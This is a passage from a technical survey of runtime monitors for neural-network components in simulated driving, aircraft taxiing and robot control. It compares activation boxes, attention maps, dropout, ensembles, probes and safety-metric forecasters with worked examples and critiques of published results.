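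Boxes are also sensitive to outliers, because one unusual training image can stretch a range. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) uses a range for each neuron that covers about 95% of its values. Some neurons will then fall outside their range on almost any image. With 100 independent neurons, all would be in range only about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). The monitor therefore raises an alarm only when too few neurons are in range.

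Hashemi and colleagues also change what the monitor is meant to detect. They want it to raise an alarm whenever the network's prediction is wrong, even on a familiar image, but not when the network handles an unusual image correctly. This brings activation monitoring closer to what a safety monitor has to do.

Other researchers have made the verdict less all-or-nothing. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds a second set of boxes around the activations that accompanied wrong answers. An image whose activations fall within both sets receives the verdict "uncertain". *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many values lie outside the box, so the second image in the table would score 1 and the third would score 2.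 A graded score lets an integrator choose the balance between missed failures and false alarms.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also extend the method to convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. They record each filter's lowest and highest response and the share of positions where it is active, because recording every position separately would make the monitor react when an object merely moved sideways.

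Some activation monitors save memory by recording only whether each neuron is on or off. Cheng and colleagues describe one that accepts an image if its on-off pattern appeared in training or differs in only a few neurons from one that did. In the example above, the activations 0.40 and 0.48 would both count as on, as they do for the first training image of class A, so the monitor would accept an image that the box rejects. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) instead analyses how activations change from layer to layer, using tools that engineers normally apply to signals that vary over time.

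These methods leave the network unchanged, but they need activations for every new image. Henzinger and colleagues usually build their boxes from the training set, though they note that this is not required. An integrator with access to the activations could use its own labelled images, but a small collection would produce narrow boxes and frequent false alarms. The driving and taxiing networks return numbers, so they have no classes by which to sort the boxes. An integrator could group the images by steering angle or position instead, but it would have to test whether images in the same group produce similar activations.

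Access to activations does not guarantee useful new information. Shin and Kim find that many activation-based detectors measure how clearly the network separates its classes, which the softmax maximum already reflects, so combining these detectors with the softmax maximum helps little. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best layer and method vary between datasets, and that researchers have no agreed way of choosing them.

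### Attention maps

ThirdEye, the tool behind the early warning at the bend, uses gradients to find the parts of an image that influence the driving network most. For a network f and an image x, it calculates

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

An attention map is an image that shows, for each pixel of the input, how much the steering angle would change if that pixel changed slightly. In an example from Stocco and colleagues, the map for normal driving highlights the lanes. A few seconds before a crash, much of the attention has moved to the background.

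Gradients can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. ThirdEye therefore uses an existing method called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image, calculates a map for each noisy copy and averages the n maps:

ĥ(x) = (1/n) · Σ h(x + noise)

Stocco and colleagues use 20 copies. They then reduce each map to a single score, which is its average intensity, its average change since the previous frame, or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. The autoencoder works as in SelfOracle, but on attention maps instead of camera images. ThirdEye takes the mean or maximum of these scores over one second and compares it with a threshold set the same way as SelfOracle's.

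The two simpler scores do not match their rationale well. Stocco and colleagues expect attention to become weaker and more scattered before a failure, which would lower the average intensity, but the alarm rule they describe responds to high scores. The published formula for change sums positive and negative pixel differences, so they would cancel to zero if attention moved from the road to the sky without changing in total. The reconstruction error avoids both problems because it depends on the pattern of the whole attention map.

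Researchers have also raised doubts about attention maps in general. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) cites research showing that explanations of a network's decisions are often misleading, and that small deliberate changes to the input can manipulate them. Grewal and colleagues consider the scores derived from the maps only a proxy for the network's real uncertainty. However, ThirdEye only needs maps that look different before a failure, even if they don't explain the decision correctly, and researchers can test for that difference directly.

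To build the monitor, an integrator needs the training images and the trained network. While the car drives, the monitor needs gradients for every image it checks. The integrator does not have to retrain the network or change its architecture.

### Variation between repeated predictions

Grewal and colleagues estimate uncertainty by getting several predictions for the same image and measuring how much they vary. A normal network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the method needs a source of variation.

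Monte Carlo dropout gets it from a common training technique. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, which prevents a network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers usually disable it once training is complete. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the network T times on the same input and calculate the variance of the predictions ŷ_t. For a single output,

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) · Σ ŷ_t² − ((1/T) · Σ ŷ_t)²

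The term 1/τ represents noise in the data. It depends on the training settings and is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which images look most uncertain. The other terms are the ordinary variance of the T predictions.

Suppose five runs estimate the taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres. The mean is 2 metres and the variance is 0.02. For another image, the estimates are 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5 metres. The mean is still 2 metres, but the variance is 1.3. A controller using the mean would steer identically in both cases, but a monitor using the variance would treat the estimate for the second image as far less reliable.

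Leaving dropout on during prediction flags poor predictions without necessarily improving them. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them on a point far beyond the period covered by the data. An ordinary network predicted an implausible value with full confidence. With dropout left on, the predicted value was also implausible, but its large variance revealed the problem.

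A deep ensemble gets its variation from separately trained copies of the network, which Grewal and colleagues start from different random weights. With N copies, the combined prediction is a mixture of the individual predictions:

p(y|x) = (1/N) · Σ p_n(y|x)

If network n predicts a mean μ_n with variance σ_n², and μ is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

Var(y) = (1/N) · Σ σ_n² + (1/N) · Σ (μ_n − μ)²

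The first term is the uncertainty that each network outputs, and the second is the disagreement between their predictions. The driving networks in this study output only a steering angle, so only the second term remains. For example, three estimates of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres have a variance of about 0.007, while estimates of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 metres have a variance of 1.5.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is meant to signal an unfamiliar image, because the training data force the networks to agree on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, an ensemble can miss errors caused by wrong labels in the training images. Every network may learn the same mistake, and their close agreement would look like certainty.

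If an integrator trains an ensemble of five new copies of the network it bought and measures only their disagreement, the score does not depend on the purchased network, which is also the main criticism of SelfOracle. The integrator can avoid this by including the purchased network in the ensemble or by comparing its output with the copies' average output.

Monte Carlo dropout requires running a version of the network with active dropout layers. Gal and Ghahramani stress that networks trained with dropout need no changes, but their theory does not cover networks trained without it. The supplier of such a network would probably have to add the layers and retrain. Grewal and colleagues added a dropout layer between each pair of layers in DAVE-2 and call the method intrusive. An ensemble does not require the original network's activations, but it does require the training data and the right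 to retrain, which a supplier may be even less willing to hand over.

### Probes trained on failures

All the methods so far rely on an assumption about what trouble looks like, such as unusual activations or disagreement between predictions. A probe learns this from examples. It is a small classifier that receives a network's activations and estimates the chance that the network is wrong. In its simplest form, it calculates

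p(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

where a stands for the activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b from cases labelled as successes or failures. Suppose a probe on two neurons has learned the weights 6 and −4 and a constant of −1. Activations of 0.03 and 0.35 give a failure probability of about 10%. If the first activation rises to 0.40, the probability becomes 50%.

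Most probes are somewhat larger. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* describes ConfidNet, which estimates confidence using an added part of the network that reads the layer before the output. Hashemi and colleagues train a separate four-layer network for the same purpose and use it to identify which neurons are most worth monitoring.

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) provides evidence that a model's activations can contain information missing from its confidence score. VGGT is a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images. Its confidence score is a useful rough guide to failure, and the network failed on 64% of the image pairs in the quarter with the lowest scores. But among pairs with similar scores, the score was little better than chance at predicting failures, while a probe trained on the network's activations could still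 predict them.

The earlier paper *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) makes a similar comparison for steering. A second network learned to predict the steering error of PilotNet, a driving network. It detected errors above five degrees better when given maps of the pixels that influenced PilotNet's output than when given the camera images. Because the task was the same in both cases, the result supports the view that PilotNet itself provides useful evidence. However, a misprediction of five degrees may not endanger the car.

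The main obstacle to training a probe is the shortage of labelled failures. An accurate network makes few errors on its training images, so those images give the probe few failures to learn from. The probe also may not recognise kinds of failure that nobody has yet encountered. An integrator with a simulator could produce more examples and label each image by whether a safety violation followed. A probe trained on these labels would learn to predict violations directly, but it would still lack information that is not in the activations, such as the true distance to the edge of the runway.

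### What the white-box label covers

The table below lists what an integrator needs for each method. Output confidence appears in it because some papers call it white-box.

| Method | To build | To run |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax maximum | Recorded probabilities, to set a threshold | Probabilities |
| Largest logit or energy score | Recorded logits, to set a threshold | Logits |
| Activation boxes | The network's activations on labelled images, usually the training set | Activations for every image |
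| ThirdEye | Training images and the trained network | Gradients for every image |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout layers, and possibly retraining | Several runs of that network for every image |
| Deep ensemble | Architecture, training data and the right to train copies | The output of every copy |
| Probe | Activations with failure labels | Activations for every image |

A supplier could meet some of these needs without meeting others. It could provide activations through an interface while keeping its images and weights secret. That would be enough for a probe if the integrator collected its own examples of failures. The supplier could also deliver a finished ensemble that returns only a prediction and a variance. The integrator would then have only black-box access, even though the supplier needed full access to build the ensemble.

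### Cost, intrusiveness and new versions

The most common objection is the computing resources required. ThirdEye has to calculate 200 gradient maps a second if it checks 10 frames a second with 20 noisy copies of each. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times for each input, and an ensemble requires training and storing several networks. Delay also matters, since a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second.

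Defenders reply that much of this work can happen in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani point out that simultaneous runs with dropout take no longer than a single run if the hardware has room for them. Activation boxes need little computation in any case, since a box for 1,000 neurons consists of 2,000 numbers and checking an image against it takes at most 2,000 comparisons. Hashemi and colleagues found that monitoring only the most relevant quarter of a layer's neurons usually reduced detection only modestly.

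Some monitors also interfere with the component. Ferreira and colleagues discuss networks that learn both to make predictions and to reject doubtful inputs. Changing the monitor then requires retraining the whole model, and the people responsible for safety cannot develop the monitor separately. Boxes, attention maps and separate probes avoid this problem because developers can add them to a finished network. With dropout, an integrator could let the original network steer and use a modified copy only to calculate the variance. The copy would require extra computation, and its variance would describe the original network only if the two were very similar.

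A monitor that looks inside the network depends on the version it was built for, and this is hard to avoid. Two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so a neuron that responds to lane markings in one version may respond to something else in the next. Boxes, thresholds and probes fitted to the old version could then give meaningless results, so the monitor needs rebuilding after each update.

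The work needed to update a detector depends on the method. For boxes, the integrator runs the new network once over the stored images and records the new ranges. If an update only adds training images and leaves the network unchanged, the integrator can widen the existing boxes. For an ensemble, the integrator has to retrain every copy. For a probe that predicts wrong outputs, the integrator can reuse old images and compare the new network's outputs with the known correct ones. A probe that predicts safety violations needs new simulations, because the new network will steer differently and take the vehicle into different situations.

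## The case for monitoring the system's behaviour instead of the component's inputs

Comparing images with the training data shows whether an input is unusual, and checking a network's internals suggests whether its output may be wrong, but an integrator needs to know whether the vehicle is about to break a safety requirement. Sharifi and colleagues argue that both kinds of monitor measure the wrong thing, because neither accounts for how the component's output affects the rest of the system.

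Unusual inputs and safety violations can occur without each other, as the earlier examples of the horse-drawn carriage and the imaginary line on the runway show. This is partly because some of the information needed to predict a violation is outside the component. If a network misjudges a bend, a slow car may stay in its lane and a fast one may leave the road. The image and activations could be the same in both cases, so a monitor that uses only those could not tell the cases apart.

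### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how well the detection of unusual inputs works as a substitute for the detection of errors. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. An ideal error monitor accepts everything in this set and rejects everything else. An ideal out-of-distribution detector instead accepts whatever comes from the same distribution as the training data, whether or not the network gets it right.

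The experiments used three collections of small labelled images (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN) as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets showed objects that belonged to none of the network's classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images with small changes meant to fool the network. With two network architectures, this gave 54 tests.

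Guérin and colleagues knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. In the tests with unknown objects, the median share of the network's errors that this detector caught was below 0.93, because the network also made errors on familiar images. The share was lower still for altered and attacked images. The detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced the network's accuracy by about 13%, but more than 80% of its answers were still right, and the detector rejected those too.

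These recall figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because the tests contained many unusual images. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 images of unknown objects. A perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 images show unknown objects, a mix closer to ordinary driving, it catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%.

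Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the softmax maximum, the energy score and the activation boxes of Henzinger and colleagues. The ranking depended on what the monitors had to detect. The boxes clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unusual inputs. An integrator who chose a monitor from published out-of-distribution results could therefore choose the wrong one.

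A small change in how the boxes are built supports the same conclusion. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when building the boxes raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68. The excluded images are in-distribution by definition, but they don't represent the inputs the network handles well.

The experiments support only part of the case for monitoring the whole system. They show that unusual inputs are a poor indicator of network errors, but not whether the same is true of errors and safety violations, because the networks classified separate images and did not control a vehicle.

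### Forecasting a safety metric

Sharifi and colleagues predict violations directly. Their method starts with a safety metric for each requirement, such as the distance metric described earlier, which reaches zero at 5 metres from the centreline.

The next step is to record the metric in simulation while the learned component controls the system. Sharifi and colleagues generated 1,996 taxiing scenarios that differed in time of day, cloud cover, starting distance from the centreline and starting heading. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into slices and draws from every slice, to cover the whole range in a limited number of runs. The runs averaged about 200 seconds each and totalled roughly 111 hours. For every second, they stored the network's two estimates and the true value of each metric.

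They then trained a forecaster, a second neural network g that predicts the metric over the next h seconds:

ŷ(t+1 … t+h) = g(h, y(t−k … t), o(t−k … t), x)

Here y(t−k … t) is the metric's recent values, o(t−k … t) is the component's recent outputs, and x is the scenario. The main aircraft experiments use a horizon h of 3 seconds, again to give a person time to take over. The forecaster uses past data from a period three times as long.

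A single best guess would be risky, because it ignores how wrong the guess might be. The forecaster therefore predicts quantiles of the metric's probability distribution. The 0.995 quantile is the value that the metric should stay below 99.5% of the time. Forecasters can learn a quantile q by minimising the quantile loss

QL = q · max(0, y − ŷ) + (1 − q) · max(0, ŷ − y).

At q = 0.995, a forecast that is 1 metre too low adds 0.995 to the loss, while one that is 1 metre too high adds 0.005. Training therefore raises the forecast until only about one outcome in 200 exceeds it.

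The monitor raises an alarm if the chosen quantile reaches zero at any point within the horizon:

max(ŷ_q(t+1), …, ŷ_q(t+h)) ≥ 0

Suppose the aircraft is 4.1 metres from the centreline and has been drifting outwards at 0.2 metres a second. The network reports a distance of only 2 metres, so the controller is steering back too weakly. The forecaster might produce these values:

| Forecast of the metric | Now | In 1 s | In 2 s | In 3 s | Highest forecast | Alarm |
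|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | No |
| 0.995 quantile | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |

Based on the median prediction, the aircraft will probably still be within its limit in three seconds, but the 0.995 quantile shows that a violation is plausible. A cautious monitor would act on that possibility.

The forecaster uses no camera images, training data, weights or activations, so it is a black-box method even under the strict definition.

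### Results for taxiing and lane keeping

Sharifi and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car that must stay within 5 metres of the centre of its lane. They reused recordings from the ThirdEye experiments, in which DAVE-2 drove 31 laps in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. They split the laps wherever the car left the track and removed very short pieces, which left 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. This dataset is less than 1% the size of the taxiing dataset and was too small for a long lookback, so the forecaster used only the last 3 seconds.

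The study compared four existing forecasters. Seq2Seq, MQCNN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer predict the whole horizon at once, while DeepAR predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction to produce the next. The Temporal Fusion Transformer had the highest F3 score for all three requirements at every quantile from the median upwards, though its lead over Seq2Seq at the median was not statistically significant for lane keeping.

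The table gives its results, averaged over 30 training runs. Each count refers to one three-second forecast, so a long violation contributes many counts.

| Requirement | Quantile | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing distance | 0.5 | 729 | 348 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| | 0.975 | 78 | 2,190 | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| | 0.995 | 17 | 4,026 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
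| Taxiing heading | 0.5 | 867 | 345 | 0.804 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| | 0.975 | 326 | 2,386 | 0.451 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| | 0.995 | 154 | 4,809 | 0.308 | 0.932 | 0.774 |
| Lane keeping | 0.5 | 56 | 13 | 0.880 | 0.627 | 0.645 |
| | 0.975 | 8 | 67 | 0.679 | 0.949 | 0.912 |
| | 0.995 | 2 | 97 | 0.605 | 0.985 | 0.927 |

A higher quantile misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. For heading, moving from the 0.975 to the 0.995 quantile catches 172 more cases and adds 2,423 false alarms, about 14 for each extra case caught, so F3 falls slightly even though it weights recall more heavily than precision. At the 0.975 quantile, the heading monitor would raise false alarms for roughly 100 seconds in every hour of taxiing. Each of these alarms could stop the aircraft or end automatic taxiing.

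A single best guess is not enough, because the forecaster missed 38% of the heading cases when it used its median prediction and 14% when it used the 0.975 quantile.

Earlier warnings are harder to produce. When Sharifi and colleagues extended the horizon for taxiing to 12 seconds, the Temporal Fusion Transformer lost accuracy and DeepAR became the best forecaster, but no forecaster did as well as the best had at 3 seconds. DeepAR also became slow, taking about 10 milliseconds per forecast with a medium lookback and much longer with the longest one, while the other three took about 2 milliseconds throughout. The researchers measured these times on a data-centre graphics card, so a vehicle's onboard computer could be slower. Memory is unlikely to be an obstacle, since peak use was at most 700 megabytes.

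Sharifi and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the distance monitor performs worst. Its F3 score fell to about 0.95 on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud. An integrator could collect more training runs in such conditions, or have a person watch more closely when they occur.

### How demanding the test was

The score for distance was 0.99, but most of the violations in that test were probably already under way when they were forecast. The number of missed cases and the recall together imply that about 48,600 forecasts covered a period with a distance violation. These came from about 1,040 runs, the 52% that had a violation in their test period, so each run had about 47 such forecasts on average. The test period was the last fifth of each run and averaged about 40 seconds. In most of these runs, the aircraft must therefore have been beyond the limit for nearly the whole period,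 as it would be if it were following an imaginary line.

It is easy to predict that such an aircraft will still be beyond the limit in the next three seconds. A persistence forecast, which assumes that the metric will keep its current value, would miss each new violation only in the three seconds before it began. If each of the 1,040 runs had one new violation in its test period, this rule would miss about 3,100 of the 48,600 cases and have an F3 of about 0.94. An alarm that never stopped would score about 0.92, because roughly half of the forecasts covered a violation. The Temporal Fusion Transformer scored 0.99, which is better than either rule would score, but by much less than that figure alone suggests.

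Heading was a harder test. The same calculation gives about 2,270 forecasts in 437 runs, or only about five per run. If each run had one violation, it lasted about three seconds, and three of the five forecasts had to come before it began. A persistence forecast would catch only the other two and have an F3 of about 0.42, compared with 0.79 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. The heading result is therefore better evidence that the forecaster can predict new violations, although its score is lower.

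The lane-keeping result is more uncertain because the test was small. The last fifth of an average episode lasted 3.5 seconds, and only about 150 forecasts covered a violation.

Sharifi and colleagues did not test a persistence forecast. They call DeepAR a competitive baseline, but it is an advanced neural network, so its results do not show how well a trivial rule would perform. They also did not run SelfOracle, ThirdEye or any other monitor of the component on the same drives, even though the lane-keeping recordings came from the ThirdEye study. The claim that forecasting a safety metric works better than monitoring inputs is therefore supported only by the argument about targets, not by direct measurement.

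The data split also made the task easier. The researchers trained the final forecasters on the first four fifths of every run and tested them on the last fifth of the same runs. This prevents a forecaster from using the future to predict the past, but the forecaster had already seen each test scenario in training. An aircraft that was following the wrong line during training was often still following it during the test. The researchers would have had to keep whole runs out of training to find out how the monitor handles a new combination of weather and starting position.

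It is also unclear how much the component's outputs contribute. DeepAR cannot process them and uses only the scenario and past values of the metric. At the 0.975 quantile for heading, it still scored 0.51, slightly above the 0.49 of Seq2Seq, which does receive the outputs. The Temporal Fusion Transformer may perform better because of the outputs, a better architecture or both. Training it without the outputs would have helped to separate these explanations.

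### What the forecaster needs

Sharifi and colleagues designed the method for integrators without access to the supplier's data or the network's internals. It needs neither, but it requires much else from the integrator.

The integrator needs a simulator and a working copy of the component to run inside it. Recorded images are not enough, because the component's outputs must affect where the vehicle goes next. The simulator also has to reproduce the component's real mistakes. If a network fails on worn runway paint and the simulator shows only fresh paint, the forecaster won't learn what happens after that failure.

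The recordings must contain a large and varied collection of violations, as Sharifi and colleagues conclude from the weaker heading and lane-keeping results. TinyTaxiNet broke the distance limit in more than half of the test periods, which is useful for training a monitor but would rule the network out for real use. A component that failed once in 10,000 runs would be much safer, but the forecaster would have almost nothing to learn from unless the integrator deliberately searched for scenarios that made the component fail.

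While the aircraft moves, the forecaster also needs the scenario parameters. The starting position is easy to record and the time of day comes from a clock, but cloud cover requires a weather report or another sensor. In both simulations the weather stayed constant during each run.

The hardest requirement to meet is a trustworthy live reading of the safety metric. The simulator gives the true distance from the centreline at every step. On a real aircraft, a position error of half a metre could make a violation of 0.2 metres look like a margin of 0.3 metres, and Sharifi and colleagues did not test the forecaster with noisy readings. The integrator also cannot replace the true distance with the camera network's own estimate. If the aircraft follows an imaginary line, the network estimates a distance near zero, so the metric would be close to −5 and appear safe throughout the violation.

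Sharifi and colleagues do not consider this requirement restrictive, because engineers should define safety requirements in measurable terms anyway. But a requirement that engineers can measure with special equipment during a test may be difficult to measure in service. It is also unclear why an aircraft with such an accurate position source needs the camera network, since the controller could steer by the position source directly. The method makes more sense where the safety measurement cannot replace the component. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that uses radar to estimate the time to a collision. Radar can measure the distance to the vehicle ahead but cannot read lane markings.

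*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes runtime assurance, a design in which monitors watch a less trusted function and switch to a safe alternative when necessary. The monitors must receive trusted inputs, and engineers must assure the monitors, the switch and the alternative to a higher level than the function they guard. A neural-network forecaster would not easily meet this standard, because engineers cannot fully verify it either.

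### Learning when a component is safe to use

Some monitors are easier to inspect and need no live reading of the safety metric. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) worked with Boeing on the original TaxiNet and treated it as a black box, without information about its training images. Their monitor learns which conditions, such as the weather or the time of day, lead the aircraft to break its requirement. Engineers call the conditions in which a system can operate safely its operational design domain.

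Torfah and colleagues use Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, to describe the possible conditions. Their program varies the time of day from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. VerifAI then samples scenarios from this description, runs them in X-Plane and checks each run against the requirement that the aircraft come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

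To turn the runs into training data, the researchers keep only information that will be available and reliable in service. They cut each run into short segments and label each segment by what happens after it, so the monitor learns to predict. In this case, they skipped the 5 time steps after each segment and labelled the segment safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of the following 10. Ignoring brief deviations keeps the monitor from reacting to errors that the aircraft corrects by itself.

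Torfah and colleagues used 500 simulations to train a decision tree, which classifies each case through a series of simple questions. They weighted the training to favour false alarms over missed dangers. The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. Alarms were much rarer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow.

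Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. A second tree therefore used information about skid marks over the last 10 time steps, and raised an alarm after the aircraft had spent 10 steps on them. A safe controller, which stood in for a human pilot, then brought the aircraft back to the centreline, and the network resumed control once the marks ended.

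An engineer can read the tree and recognise a plausible cause of failure, which is hardly possible with the Temporal Fusion Transformer. But the tree can use only the conditions that someone thought to include, which is why the first version missed a common failure. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the monitors with example runs but do not report recall or precision, so it is hard to say how many failures the second tree would still miss.

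They also suggest that it may be better to withhold the camera images and the network's outputs from the monitor, because both are unreliable in the situations that matter. Sharifi and colleagues, by contrast, give their forecaster the outputs. A monitor that doesn't receive the outputs is unaffected by errors in them, but it also cannot detect a sudden mistake by the network in weather that is normally safe. Without the camera images, the integrator also needs another source of information about some conditions, such as a recent survey of the runway for skid marks.

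*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) extends the approach to autonomous driving and uses counterexamples to improve the monitor. In such a procedure, a tool runs the system with a provisional monitor, searches for missed violations and false alarms, adds them to the training data, and learns a new monitor. This uses simulator time more efficiently than random runs because each round concentrates on cases the current monitor gets wrong.

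A later method deals more directly with the missing live reading. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, assume that the monitor never sees the true state of the system, only noisy observations related to it. They use simulation runs to learn a hidden Markov model, which describes how the true state changes from step to step and which observations each state tends to produce. The risk after a sequence of observations τ is

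R(τ) = E[r(π) | τ],

where π is the unknown path of true states and r(π) is the probability that a violation will follow it within the chosen horizon.

Suppose the observations suggest a 70% chance that an aircraft is near the centreline, where the risk of a violation is 0.05, and a 30% chance that it is near the limit, where the risk is 0.5. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.185. The monitor raises an alarm if the overall risk exceeds a threshold.

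The transition probabilities come from a limited number of runs, so Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for each one and calculate the highest risk the intervals allow. If the risk near the limit is between 0.4 and 0.6 and nothing else changes, the monitor uses 0.6 and the overall risk becomes 0.215. In their experiments, this approach was safer and more accurate than classifiers trained directly on the same amount of data. The integrator still needs the true state during simulation and must know in advance which states are possible and which can follow one another. Listing these is feasible for a few variables such as position and heading, but much harder for a busy street.

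### Learning from drivers who take over

Carmakers that test vehicles on the road can collect failures without a simulator. When an automated car cannot handle a situation, it returns control to the driver, or the driver takes over. Engineers call this a disengagement. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, 2020) treat the whole car as a black box and train a classifier on the moments before past disengagements.

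*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) compares several sources of information for predicting disengagements. The simplest is the car's state, which consists of its speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turning. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, takes several seconds of these values and estimates the chance of a disengagement. Another version uses the car's planned trajectories, and a third uses camera images.

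| Information | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| State of the car | 78.8% |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

The combined version predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds in advance and raised false alarms in fewer than 15% of the sequences without a disengagement. Seven seconds is more than twice the warning time of the main forecasts by Sharifi and colleagues, although the predicted events differ.

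Images were the best single source, so the results do not support monitoring the system's motion alone. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* suggests that this is because state data reveal only fast changes shortly before a failure. When a car approaches confusing roadworks at a steady speed, its speed and steering look normal until it reacts, but the camera can show the roadworks several seconds earlier. However, unlike SelfOracle, Kuhn's classifier uses images to learn which scenes have led to disengagements, so an unusual but harmless scene need not trigger an alarm.

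A false-alarm rate of 15% would be a serious problem on the road. If the monitor judged one independent sequence every ten seconds, it would raise 54 false alarms an hour. A disengagement is also only a rough substitute for a safety violation. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation safely, and a violation that neither the driver nor the car detects is not labelled.

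The method needs nothing from a component's supplier, but it needs a large test fleet. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used more than 2,600 disengagements that BMW development vehicles recorded over six months, because no public data existed. A small integrator could not easily collect as many. According to the Technical University of Munich's announcement *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the classifier can recognise only kinds of situation it has seen before. Probes trained on failures have the same weakness.

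### Predicting the result of a planned action

In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) combine images with a forecast of what a robot's next action will do. They point out that a scene can look normal just before the robot makes a damaging movement. From the same position, one action may lead to recovery and another to failure, so a monitor that examines only the current image cannot tell the two cases apart.

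Liu and colleagues first train a detector on camera images from successful and failed attempts at a task. They know only whether each attempt succeeded, not when a failed one began to go wrong, so they give every image from a successful attempt a risk of 0 and raise the risk in a failed attempt steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The detector learns to summarise each image in a short list of numbers and compute a risk score from them.

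A second network takes the current summary and the actions proposed by the robot's control network, and predicts the summary after those actions. The detector scores the predicted summary the same way it scores the current one. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold. It uses the control network's outputs but not its internals. Liu and colleagues tested it against out-of-distribution detectors and against monitors that do use internals.

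The forecast improved the results modestly. Liu and colleagues use a score between 0 and 1 that rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms and missed failures. Adding the forecast raised the detector's score from 0.671 to 0.701 with the control network OpenVLA, and from 0.750 to 0.780 with another control network, π0.

The training data was easy to collect because these networks failed often. OpenVLA completed 53.6% of its attempts and π0 completed 80.4%. A failure meant an unfinished task, which need not endanger anyone. To use the method as a safety monitor, an integrator would have to label each attempt by whether the robot broke a safety requirement, and a robot ready for sale should provide far fewer examples of violations.

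## Does access to internals improve detection?

Most of the monitors described so far were tested on different failures, so their published scores don't reliably show how much each kind of access improves detection. In the most direct comparison for driving, Grewal and colleagues applied SelfOracle, ThirdEye, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles to the same 265 failures, in which a simulated car left the road.

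The failures come from three sets of recorded drives in which DAVE-2 steered the car. The first set contains 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as snow at night. The second contains 30 laps in milder rain, fog and snow, without large changes in brightness. The third contains drives in sunny weather with faulty versions of DAVE-2. The researchers looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure and averaged the results, which the table gives as percentages.

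| Monitor | F3, extreme weather | F3, milder weather | F3, faulty models | Average F3 | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 | 79 | 96 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78 | 94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37 | 92 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60 | 79 |
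| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24 | 88 |

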